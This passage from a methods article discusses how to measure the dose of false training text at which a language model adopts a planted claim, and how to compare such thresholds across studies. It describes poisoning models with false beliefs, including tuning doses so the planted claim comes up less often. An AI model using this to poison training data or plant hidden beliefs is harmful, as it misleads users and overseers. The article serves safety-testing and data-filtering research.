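| Kimi-Linear-48B | 3.8 | 3.9% | 4.7% |

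Abbott's correction is good enough for seven of the eight models. It misses nearly half the effect for the smallest model, because that model often loses the game even when trained only on true statements.

Both corrections also add uncertainty. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, point out that Abbott's formula gives no measure of variance. They call it invalid to reuse the uncorrected score's variance, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. The same applies to the rescaled 29%. The control's win rate had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across runs. Raising or lowering it by that much would change the result to 25% or 34%, even if both rates of false choices were exact. One remedy is to resample the pairs of training runs many times, repeat the whole calculation each time, and report the spread of the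 results.

#### What the ceiling represents

The models had already learned the true capitals from many kinds of text in pretraining. Without any further training, Llama-3.1-8B won 299 of 300 games and Gemma won all 300, so the control's win rate mostly reflects pretraining. The 2% for Llama means that the planted claim had about 2% of the effect of a well-known fact, not that the model learns falsehoods fifty times more slowly than truths.

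Measuring that would require true facts the model doesn't know yet. Researchers could teach it those facts with as many statements as they used for the planted claim, and use its score on them as the ceiling. The planted claim's share of that ceiling would probably be higher, since a newly learned fact is unlikely to affect the game as strongly as Paris does.

The untouched model still shouldn't replace the truthful control in the formula, because Gemma won only 268 of 300 games after training with 128 true statements per country.

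### Fit a curve and compare the doses

Once the scores are on a common scale, the reader can fit a dose-response curve to each study and compare the doses that produce the same effect. The ED50 is the usual choice because the data normally determine the dose best in the middle of the curve. But with some metrics, the effect stays below 50% at every tested dose. Gemma's rescaled effect in the game is 12% at 1,000 statements and 20% at 4,000. A straight line through these two points on a logarithmic dose scale reaches 50% at more than 600,000 statements. That is about 160 times the highest dose anyone tested, which is too far beyond the data to report as an ED50.

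Toxicologists avoid this problem with the benchmark dose, the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a small, fixed change in response, such as 10%. The European Food Safety Authority presented it in 2009 as an alternative to the no-observed-adverse-effect level, which is the highest tested dose at which researchers see no harmful effect. A small experiment may miss a real effect and so make that level look higher. A benchmark dose can lie between the tested doses, and its uncertainty grows when the data are poor.

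Slocum and colleagues estimate that adoption starts between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. This range resembles the older kind of estimate, because its ends are neighbouring test doses, not the limits of a confidence interval. A benchmark of 10% of the full effect would at least let a reader compare the two capital tests in Gemma. The direct test passes that level below 128 statements per country, and the game passes it between 128 and 1,000. The estimate for the game is rough because the runs at those two doses used different training recipes.

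EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2022) calls for a lower and an upper bound on the benchmark dose and uses the ratio between them to measure uncertainty. A ratio also suits studies of planted claims, because the tested doses usually increase by multiples. The lower bound matters most for food safety and for deciding how much false text to leave in training data, but comparing studies requires both bounds.

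Since 2017, EFSA has also recommended averaging over several plausible curve shapes. This would help in studies with only three or four doses, where quite different curves can fit equally well. The bounds should come from variation between training runs and between claims. Asking one trained model another thousand questions makes its score more precise but gives little information about how the next model would turn out.

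*Analysis of Biological Assays*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, tells analysts to select their data by a scheme fixed in advance and to exclude only data with known technical faults. Researchers comparing belief studies should do the same, but they should not follow the chapter in counting a curve that rises and then falls as a technical fault. In a belief study such a curve may be real, since heavy training on false text can damage a model's ability to do the task.

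### Convert through models scored on both metrics

After these steps, study A might have an ED50 for answer preference and study B an ED50 for Fermi estimates. The two numbers still can't be compared directly, because one task may need a larger dose than the other in any model. To find out how much larger, researchers have to score the same trained models on both metrics.

The calculation resembles one used to compare drugs. USP's *Design and Development of Biological Assays* describes relative potency as a unitless number obtained by comparing the dose-response curves of a test drug and a standard. The test drug should behave like a diluted or concentrated version of the standard. If it takes twice as much of the test drug to produce every effect, its relative potency is one half. On a logarithmic dose scale, its curve then has the same shape as the standard's but is shifted a fixed distance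 to the right.

The analogy is imperfect because pharmacologists compare two drugs using the same test, whereas researchers here apply two different tests to one kind of false text. There is no general reason to expect two tests to behave like dilutions of each other, so researchers have to establish this from the data.

#### A worked conversion

The following studies and numbers are invented. Study A reports an ED50 of 100 documents on answer preference, and study B reports an ED50 of 2,000 documents on Fermi estimates. Their documents are equally long, and each model received one claim. At face value, B's models needed 20 times as much false text as A's.

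A third group trains models at a range of doses and scores all of them on both metrics. The ED50 for Fermi estimates is 9 times the ED50 for answer preference, with an interval of 5 to 16. Study A's result therefore becomes

$$100 \times 9 = 900 \text{ documents}$$

on the Fermi scale, with an interval of 500 to 1,600. The gap between the studies shrinks from 20-fold to $2{,}000/900$, or 2.2-fold, with an interval of 1.25 to 4.

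That interval covers only the uncertainty in the conversion ratio. Each study's own ED50 could also be off, say by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the three errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale and widen the interval for the gap to about 1 to 5, so the two studies might agree completely. Any real gap that remains could come from the models, the claims, the documents or the training recipe. Even a small choice in the recipe can matter. When Slocum and colleagues planted claims through invented chats, training on the assistant's replies alone worked less well than also training on the user's messages.

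#### What exams and benchmarks have in common with belief metrics

Exam boards have a similar problem when two groups of students take different exams. If some questions appear in both exams, the answers to those show how much better one group is. The remaining difference in scores reflects how much harder one exam is. Test theorists call this equating. Exam boards can also equate two exams by having the same students take both, which corresponds to scoring the same models on two metrics.

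Two tests can be equated in the strict sense only if they measure the same ability. A recall metric and a use metric measure different abilities, so a conversion ratio between them is only an average relationship. It holds for models and claims similar to those used to estimate it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 AI benchmarks on one scale with a method close to that of test theory. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and fitted

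$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply the score rises. With the logarithm of the dose in place of capability and the logarithm of the ED50 in place of difficulty, this is the Hill equation with a baseline of 0 and a ceiling of 1. If two belief metrics have the same $\alpha$, the difference in their difficulties is the logarithm of the conversion ratio.

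Ho and colleagues also tried to relate the benchmarks to measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of how long a task models can complete. For 20 of the 38 benchmarks, fewer than five models had both scores. One mathematics benchmark fitted METR's data almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.97$), but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues warn that so few points can easily produce a high correlation. A conversion ratio between two belief metrics could mislead for the same reason if it comes from only three or four trained models.

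They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well. Use metrics may have the same problem, because many barely rise at the tested doses. A single scale also didn't fit every model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Similarly, a model trained on varied documents may do better on use metrics than its recall score would predict.

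### When not to convert

A single ratio works only if it is the same at every level of effect. *Risk-Based Similarity Testing for Potency Assays Using MCMC Simulations* states this as a requirement for drugs: relative potency is meaningful only if the curves are parallel. If the slopes differ, the ratio between the doses that produce a share $f$ of the full effect is

$$\frac{d_B(f)}{d_A(f)} = \frac{\text{ED50}_B}{\text{ED50}_A} \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{1}{h_B} - \frac{1}{h_A}}$$

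If the exponent in the invented example is 1 for answer preference and 2 for Fermi estimates, the dose ratio is 27 at 10% of the full effect, 9 at 50% and 3 at 90%. A reader could use the ratio of 9 to convert ED50s, but would be wrong by a factor of three if the studies had reported the dose at the first signs of adoption, taken here as 10% of the full effect.

Some metrics can't have parallel dose-response curves even if they depend on the same underlying preference. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, exact recitation of five tokens needs 8 times the dose that answer preference needs to reach 10%, but only 3.5 times the dose to reach 90%.

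Metrics with different ceilings cause a similar problem. Suppose each effect is measured as a percentage of the effect of a known fact. If the effect on Fermi estimates never exceeds 40%, no dose can produce an effect on that metric equal to a 60% effect on answer preference.

With four doses and large variation between runs, a significance test would miss all but the most extreme differences between the slopes, so a nonsignificant result isn't enough to treat the curves as parallel. Drug researchers can instead use an equivalence test, which accepts the curves as parallel only if the data show that the ratio of their slopes lies within set limits. The limits have to balance the risk of rejecting parallel curves against the risk of accepting ones that aren't, and setting them often takes data from earlier experiments. Few belief studies have such data, so researchers would have to base the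 limits on how large an error in the converted dose they could tolerate.

The two capital tests fail the requirement. In the smallest model, doubling the dose to 1,000 statements per country nearly doubled false choices on the direct test, but raised the rescaled effect in the game only from 23% to 29%. The data still give a lower limit on the ratio of the ED50s for Qwen3.5-9B. It preferred the false capital in 98% of direct comparisons at 128 statements, but the rescaled effect in the game was only 5% at 4,000. Reaching half the effect of a known fact therefore takes more than 31 times the dose in the game as on the direct test, if the effect in the game ever gets that high.

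One metric also can't be converted into another when the two move in opposite directions. In the bushfire experiment, the planted number nearly disappeared from the replies as training went on, while wrong decisions became slightly more common. A ratio fitted to those results would convert a drop in recall into a rise in use of the number. After subtracting the neutral control, both measures fell, but the ratio still doesn't work because the effect on decisions fell far less than recall did.

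Finally, a ratio from one kind of claim may not hold for another. Sutradhar and Roger compared SDF with their own method, which supplies the fact in the prompt. On Fermi estimates and questions about a claim's consequences, the two methods performed similarly for blatant falsehoods, subtle technical falsehoods and false versions of past events, but SDF did clearly better for events after the model's training data ended. The kind of claim could plausibly change how two metrics compare too.

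Researchers can check whether two sets of claims are similar by measuring the probability the model assigns to each claim before training. Slocum and colleagues also asked the untrained model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings predicted SDF's success less well than the probabilities did. The documents have to be similar too. Variety mainly helps wider reasoning, so a ratio measured on repetitive documents would probably be too high for varied ones.

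### When only published summaries exist

Most readers have no models scored on both metrics, and often no full curves, but they can still set limits. If a study doesn't report a control, the raw score is normally an upper limit on the effect of the false text. If it reports a control but not how well the metric registers a true fact, Abbott's correction gives a lower limit, because it assumes a ceiling of 100% and the true ceiling can't be higher. For the smallest capital model, that limit would be 15.5%, compared with the rescaled 29%. If the lowest dose in a study already passed the cut-off, the study gives only an upper limit on the threshold, and if no dose passed it, only a lower limit.

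Readers can also calculate how large the conversion ratio would have to be to explain the whole gap. For the invented studies A and B, it would have to be 20. The four metrics in the earlier example differed by up to 33-fold on the same models, so the metrics alone could explain a 20-fold gap. A gap of that size is therefore not evidence that one study's models were easier to mislead, though they may have been. The metrics would be a much less likely explanation for a 1,000-fold gap.

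Sometimes the known differences in measurement all shift the comparison in the same direction, which allows a firmer conclusion. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, false answers became the majority at a dose of at most 115,000 to 210,000 tokens per claim. Slocum and colleagues put the start of adoption at 1 to 5 million tokens, 5 to 43 times as much. Both groups mainly asked direct questions.

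The cut-offs can't explain this gap. A majority of answers is normally a stricter standard than the start of adoption, so a shared cut-off would leave the gap as it is or widen it. The treatment of unclear answers can't explain it either. Churina and colleagues kept them in the total, which lowers the rate of false answers, while Slocum and colleagues left them out, so a shared rule would tend to widen the gap.

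The cause is therefore more likely something other than these scoring choices. Churina and colleagues trained much smaller models, with at most 7 billion parameters compared with 70 billion. The documents and training recipes also differed, and the published figures don't show which difference mattered most.

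## How to choose metrics and doses for a new study

A new study should start from the decision its threshold will inform, because that decision determines which metrics matter and which errors are dangerous. For the same claim and model, the relevant dose may be tens of documents for a training-data filter but thousands for a safety test.

### Matching metrics to the decision

To set a data filter, a researcher needs to know the lowest dose at which any harmful effect appears. The preference margin is sensitive enough to help find this dose, but a filter based on it alone would be too strict, since many shifts in the margin have no visible effect. A use metric close to the feared harm, such as false medical advice, shows whether a shift matters. The researcher should decide before training how large an effect counts as harm, for example 5 percentage points above the truthful control. The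 filter should then use the lower end of the interval for the dose that causes an effect that large.

Adding metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a dose is harmless and each of ten independent metrics has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. An effect that appears on only one metric therefore needs to be confirmed in newly trained models.

Calling a dose safe because its effect wasn't statistically significant is the opposite mistake, and a more dangerous one for a filter. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend an equivalence test instead, which requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall inside a limit set in advance. For a filter, only the upper end of the interval has to meet the limit, since fewer false answers do no harm. They revisited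 a comparison of two training methods whose scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.006. With two runs per method, the chance of showing that the difference was below 0.01 was about 3%. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

A researcher who plants a belief for a safety test needs the dose at which the model acts on the claim and maintains it when challenged. The metric for whether the model acts on the claim should resemble the planned test as closely as possible. A researcher who measures only recall could stop raising the dose too early, and one who only challenges the model could mistake a general tendency to defend its answers for belief in the claim. Challenging the model on unrelated questions as well helps to detect this tendency.

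Too high a dose is also a problem. Slocum and colleagues found that cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 8,000 made models much less likely to bring up the claim where it didn't belong, but also weakened their belief in it. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the claim. A new study therefore needs a metric for unwanted mentions, and an upper limit on the dose as well as a lower one. Cost is a minor constraint, since generating 40,000 documents costs about $80 with the model Slocum and colleagues mostly used.

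An average over training runs can mislead a researcher who will go on to use one particular model. If seven runs in ten produce a model that fully adopts the claim and three produce a model that doesn't adopt it at all, the average adoption rate is 70%, but each model's own rate is either 100% or 0%. For this researcher, the useful dose is the one at which nearly every run produces a model that adopts the claim.

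To detect damaged models, an audit needs a recall test, a task such as the game, and some tasks whose answers don't depend on the false claim. The retrained capital models would have passed a recall test, yet they played the game worse than chance. Their game scores alone would have revealed a problem, but not whether the models believed the falsehood or had lost the ability to play.

Putting the true fact in the prompt also helps to tell these failures apart. Tian and Rizoiu tried this in a small test on one model retrained after the milder form of false training. Correct decisions rose from 43 to 55 out of 55, whereas an irrelevant fact raised them only to 44. When told to use the false capital, such retrained models chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for truthfully trained models after the same retraining. Both groups had done equally well on direct comparisons, so the instruction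 revealed a difference that those comparisons had not shown.

### A minimal design

Researchers should test every trained model with at least one recall metric, one use metric and one continuous margin, since testing takes little compute compared with training. They should first check that the model can do the use task at all. For their retraining experiments, Tian and Rizoiu required 90% on direct comparisons and 80% in the game before any false training. In another planned experiment, the models got only 52 to 55 of 120 decisions right when 80% was required, and the researchers cancelled the main comparison instead of lowering the requirement.

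Doses should rise by a constant factor. On a Hill curve with an exponent of 1, five doses in threefold steps, from one ninth of the ED50 to nine times the ED50, produce 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the full effect. The doses also have to cover the curve for every metric. If the ED50 is 100 documents for recall and 900 for use, seven doses from 11 to 8,100 documents cover this range for both. An eighth dose of about 24,000 documents would bring the use metric to 96% of its full effect and show whether it is levelling off. Including the zero dose, the study would then have nine doses.

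A pilot with one run at each of three widely spaced doses can show roughly what range of doses the study should cover. If the curve is steep, the researcher can add doses in the middle, using a rule fixed in advance.

All runs should have the same length, with neutral text making up the rest of the training data. Otherwise, a higher dose also means more training steps. Even in runs of equal length, the share of false text rises with its amount, so separating the effects of share and amount requires repeating some doses in much longer runs.

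Each dose needs its own truthful control, matched as closely as the claim allows. For the false claim that the spleen is on the right side of the body, Tian and Rizoiu used true and false training texts with the same number of tokens. The words "left" and "right" each occurred 1,979 times in both texts, so a model couldn't learn to favour "right" only because it had seen the word more often.

To separate the effects of document number and variety, the researcher can hold total exposures at 900 and compare three treatments: 900 varied documents, 100 varied documents seen nine times each, and 900 documents of a single type. The study should also include several plausible and several implausible claims, because a threshold from a single claim about cakes may depend on something peculiar to cakes.

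### Why the trained model is the unit of replication

Asking each model more questions can't make up for training too few models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore counts each training run as one unit and treats all checkpoints from that run as repeated measurements.

Suppose the average adoption rate over many runs is 50%, and individual runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher trains five models and asks each of them 200 questions. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. But answers from the same model are correlated, because they all share that model's tendency to adopt the claim. The actual standard error is

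$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\left(0.10^2 + \frac{0.24}{200}\right)} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. The first term is the variation between runs. The second is the noise from asking a limited number of questions, where 0.24 is the average variance of one answer within a run. The 1,000 answers are worth only about 112 independent ones.

| Design | Answers | Standard error if answers were independent | Actual standard error |
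|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 200 questions each | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 5 models, 2,000 questions each | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 models, 200 questions each | 2,000 | 1.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 models, 50 questions each | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |

Doubling the number of models makes the estimate more precise, but asking ten times as many questions hardly helps. The simplest correct analysis calculates one score per model and uses only those scores. With five models, the naive 95% interval would be ±3 points. The correct interval is about ±13, because the researcher also has to estimate the variation between runs from only five numbers.

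Real runs can vary even more. Tian and Rizoiu found that a model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points lower on the MMLU exam than one trained on true capitals. The interval for this difference, −0.86 to +0.24, included only the uncertainty from the 14,042 questions. When they trained two more pairs with new seeds, the differences were −0.35 and +10.45. The last was so large because the truthful control in that pair did unusually badly.

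Results also vary between training runs in studies that don't involve false data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this variation was roughly twice the sampling variation that error bars usually show. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a test score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items, which looked like an effect of the amount of data. With three new seeds, the average score was about 0.04 at every size. A dose-response curve with one model per dose could show a false trend for the same reason.

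The questions put to one model can also form clusters with correlated answers, so ten rewordings of one question aren't ten independent tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error, which counts a group of perfectly correlated questions as one observation. This correction becomes unreliable with few questions or clusters, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) offers a Bayesian model of the clusters as an alternative.

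Runs that never reach the cut-off belong in the estimate too. Suppose four series of runs reach it at 300, 900, 900 and 2,700 documents, and a fifth still hasn't reached it at 8,100. The geometric mean is 900 if the fifth is left out and about 1,400 if it is counted as 8,100, which is still too low a value for it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* treats such runs as lower bounds, and runs that have already reached the cut-off at their first test as upper bounds.

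A pilot can show how much results vary between runs, and therefore how many runs the study needs, but a small pilot may underestimate the variation. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance, instead of the pilot's estimate of it, made studies much less likely to be too small.

### Checking the judge

People should label a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. At least two people should label each answer, so that the researcher can see whether the label has a clear meaning. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

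$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance.

In the bushfire study, two annotators also judged whether each of 240 answers responded to the question. They agreed on 126 (52.5%). Chance alone would have produced about 46% agreement, so kappa was only 0.12. Tian and Rizoiu therefore reported no result that depended on this label, and kept every answer in the total. Dropping "unresponsive" answers could have changed the main result considerably. The false-trained models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, or 42%. If one annotator's labels had kept 30 of those answers and the other's had kept 20, with all 15 assertions included in both sets, the rate would have been 50% or 75%, depending on the annotator.

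Kappa can also make excellent agreement look poor. The same annotators checked 240 answers for an unsupported figure for the share of fires with a certain cause. They disagreed on only one answer, but kappa was 0.80 because nearly all the answers had the same label, which put chance agreement at about 98%. This "kappa paradox", described in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), is likely at low doses, where few answers adopt the claim. For such skewed labels, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

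If a language model does the grading, the researcher also has to compare its labels with human labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the agreement among five human annotators as the standard, since a judge model is unlikely to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

Even a fairly good judge can create a false effect at low doses. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of the answers that adopt the claim and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A true rate of 0% then appears as 5%, and a true rate of 2% as 6.7%. Subtracting the truthful control's rate removes the false alarms if they are equally common in both groups, but the measured effect is still 15% too small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction and a confidence interval based on a set of human-labelled answers. That set should include answers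 from every dose, because mixed answers may be more common at some doses than at others.

### Keeping tuning separate from measurement

Researchers often try several recipes before the main runs. The metric used to pick the best recipe shouldn't also be used to estimate the threshold, because the top score may be partly luck. If five recipes all have a true adoption rate of 50% and each measurement has a standard error of 4.7 points, the highest score will average about 55.5%, so a threshold taken from those runs would be too low. Training directly against the metric is even worse, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge about their own reinforcement learning.

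Slocum and colleagues developed their recipe on Llama 3.3 70B, which scored highest among the open models they compared. They can't tell whether Llama is easier to mislead or the recipe suits it better. They also chose their system prompts by Context Comparison score, which gives the prompted model an advantage on that metric.

The remedy is to settle on the recipe first, then measure the threshold in new runs with claims and question types that were not used to choose the recipe.

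### A reporting example

The following study is fictional, and all its numbers are invented. Its purpose is to set a limit for a data filter.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | How many false documents per claim a filter may leave in |
| Harm level, fixed in advance | 5 points above the truthful control on direct questions or tasks |
| Training | Continued pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model, one pass over 100 million tokens |
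| Claims | 4 plausible and 4 implausible, all in the same model |
| Doses per claim | 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens; at most 5% of the run |
| Variety | 20 document types; extra runs at 1,000 exposures with 100 documents seen ten times, and with one document type |
| Controls | Same documents with the true statement, at every dose and in the extra runs |
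| Replication | 5 seeds per condition, 95 models; one fitted curve per seed |
| Unclear answers | Kept in the total; at 1,000 documents, 6% on direct questions and 31% on tasks |
| Ability | Truthful controls completed at least 88% of tasks at every dose |
| Judge check | 400 answers, 50 per dose; two blinded annotators agreed on 95% (kappa 0.86); judge caught 85% of adoptions and wrongly flagged 4% of other answers |
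| Tuning | Recipe chosen with three other claims and a multiple-choice test |

The results give the dose at which each metric reaches the stated effect, with 95% intervals.

| Metric and effect | Plausible claims | Implausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Preference margin, 1 above control | Below 10 documents | 28 (12–65) |
| Direct questions, 5 points above control | 45 (22–92) | 240 (110–520) |
| Tasks, 5 points above control | 170 (60–480) | 2,100 (700 to beyond 10,000) |

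Based on these results, the filter should leave in at most 22 documents per claim, or about 11,000 tokens. The study tested only one run length, so this limit may not hold in a larger training set. One of the five seeds never reached the harm level on tasks for implausible claims, so the estimate includes only a lower bound on the dose for that seed. The largest effect on tasks was 38 points, so the study didn't find a dose at which a model reliably acts on a planted claim.

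### Warning signs in published claims

- The threshold comes without a metric, a cut-off or a unit of dose.
- The dose is a percentage that covers many claims together, and the study doesn't give the tokens per claim.
- The lowest tested dose already passes the cut-off, but the study reports that dose as the threshold instead of an upper limit.
- There is one model per dose, or the error bars reflect only the number of questions.
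- The only comparison is with the untouched model.
- The study excludes ambiguous answers or refusals without giving their number at each dose.
- The researchers chose the scoring rule after reading the answers, or tuned the recipe on the metric that supplies the threshold.
- The study calls a dose harmless because a difference between two or three runs wasn't significant.
- A general benchmark takes the place of a test of the claim. Only six of MMLU's 14,042 questions mention the spleen. Tian and Rizoiu's false-trained model got both questions about its location right, although it preferred the false answer on all 12 of their targeted location tests.
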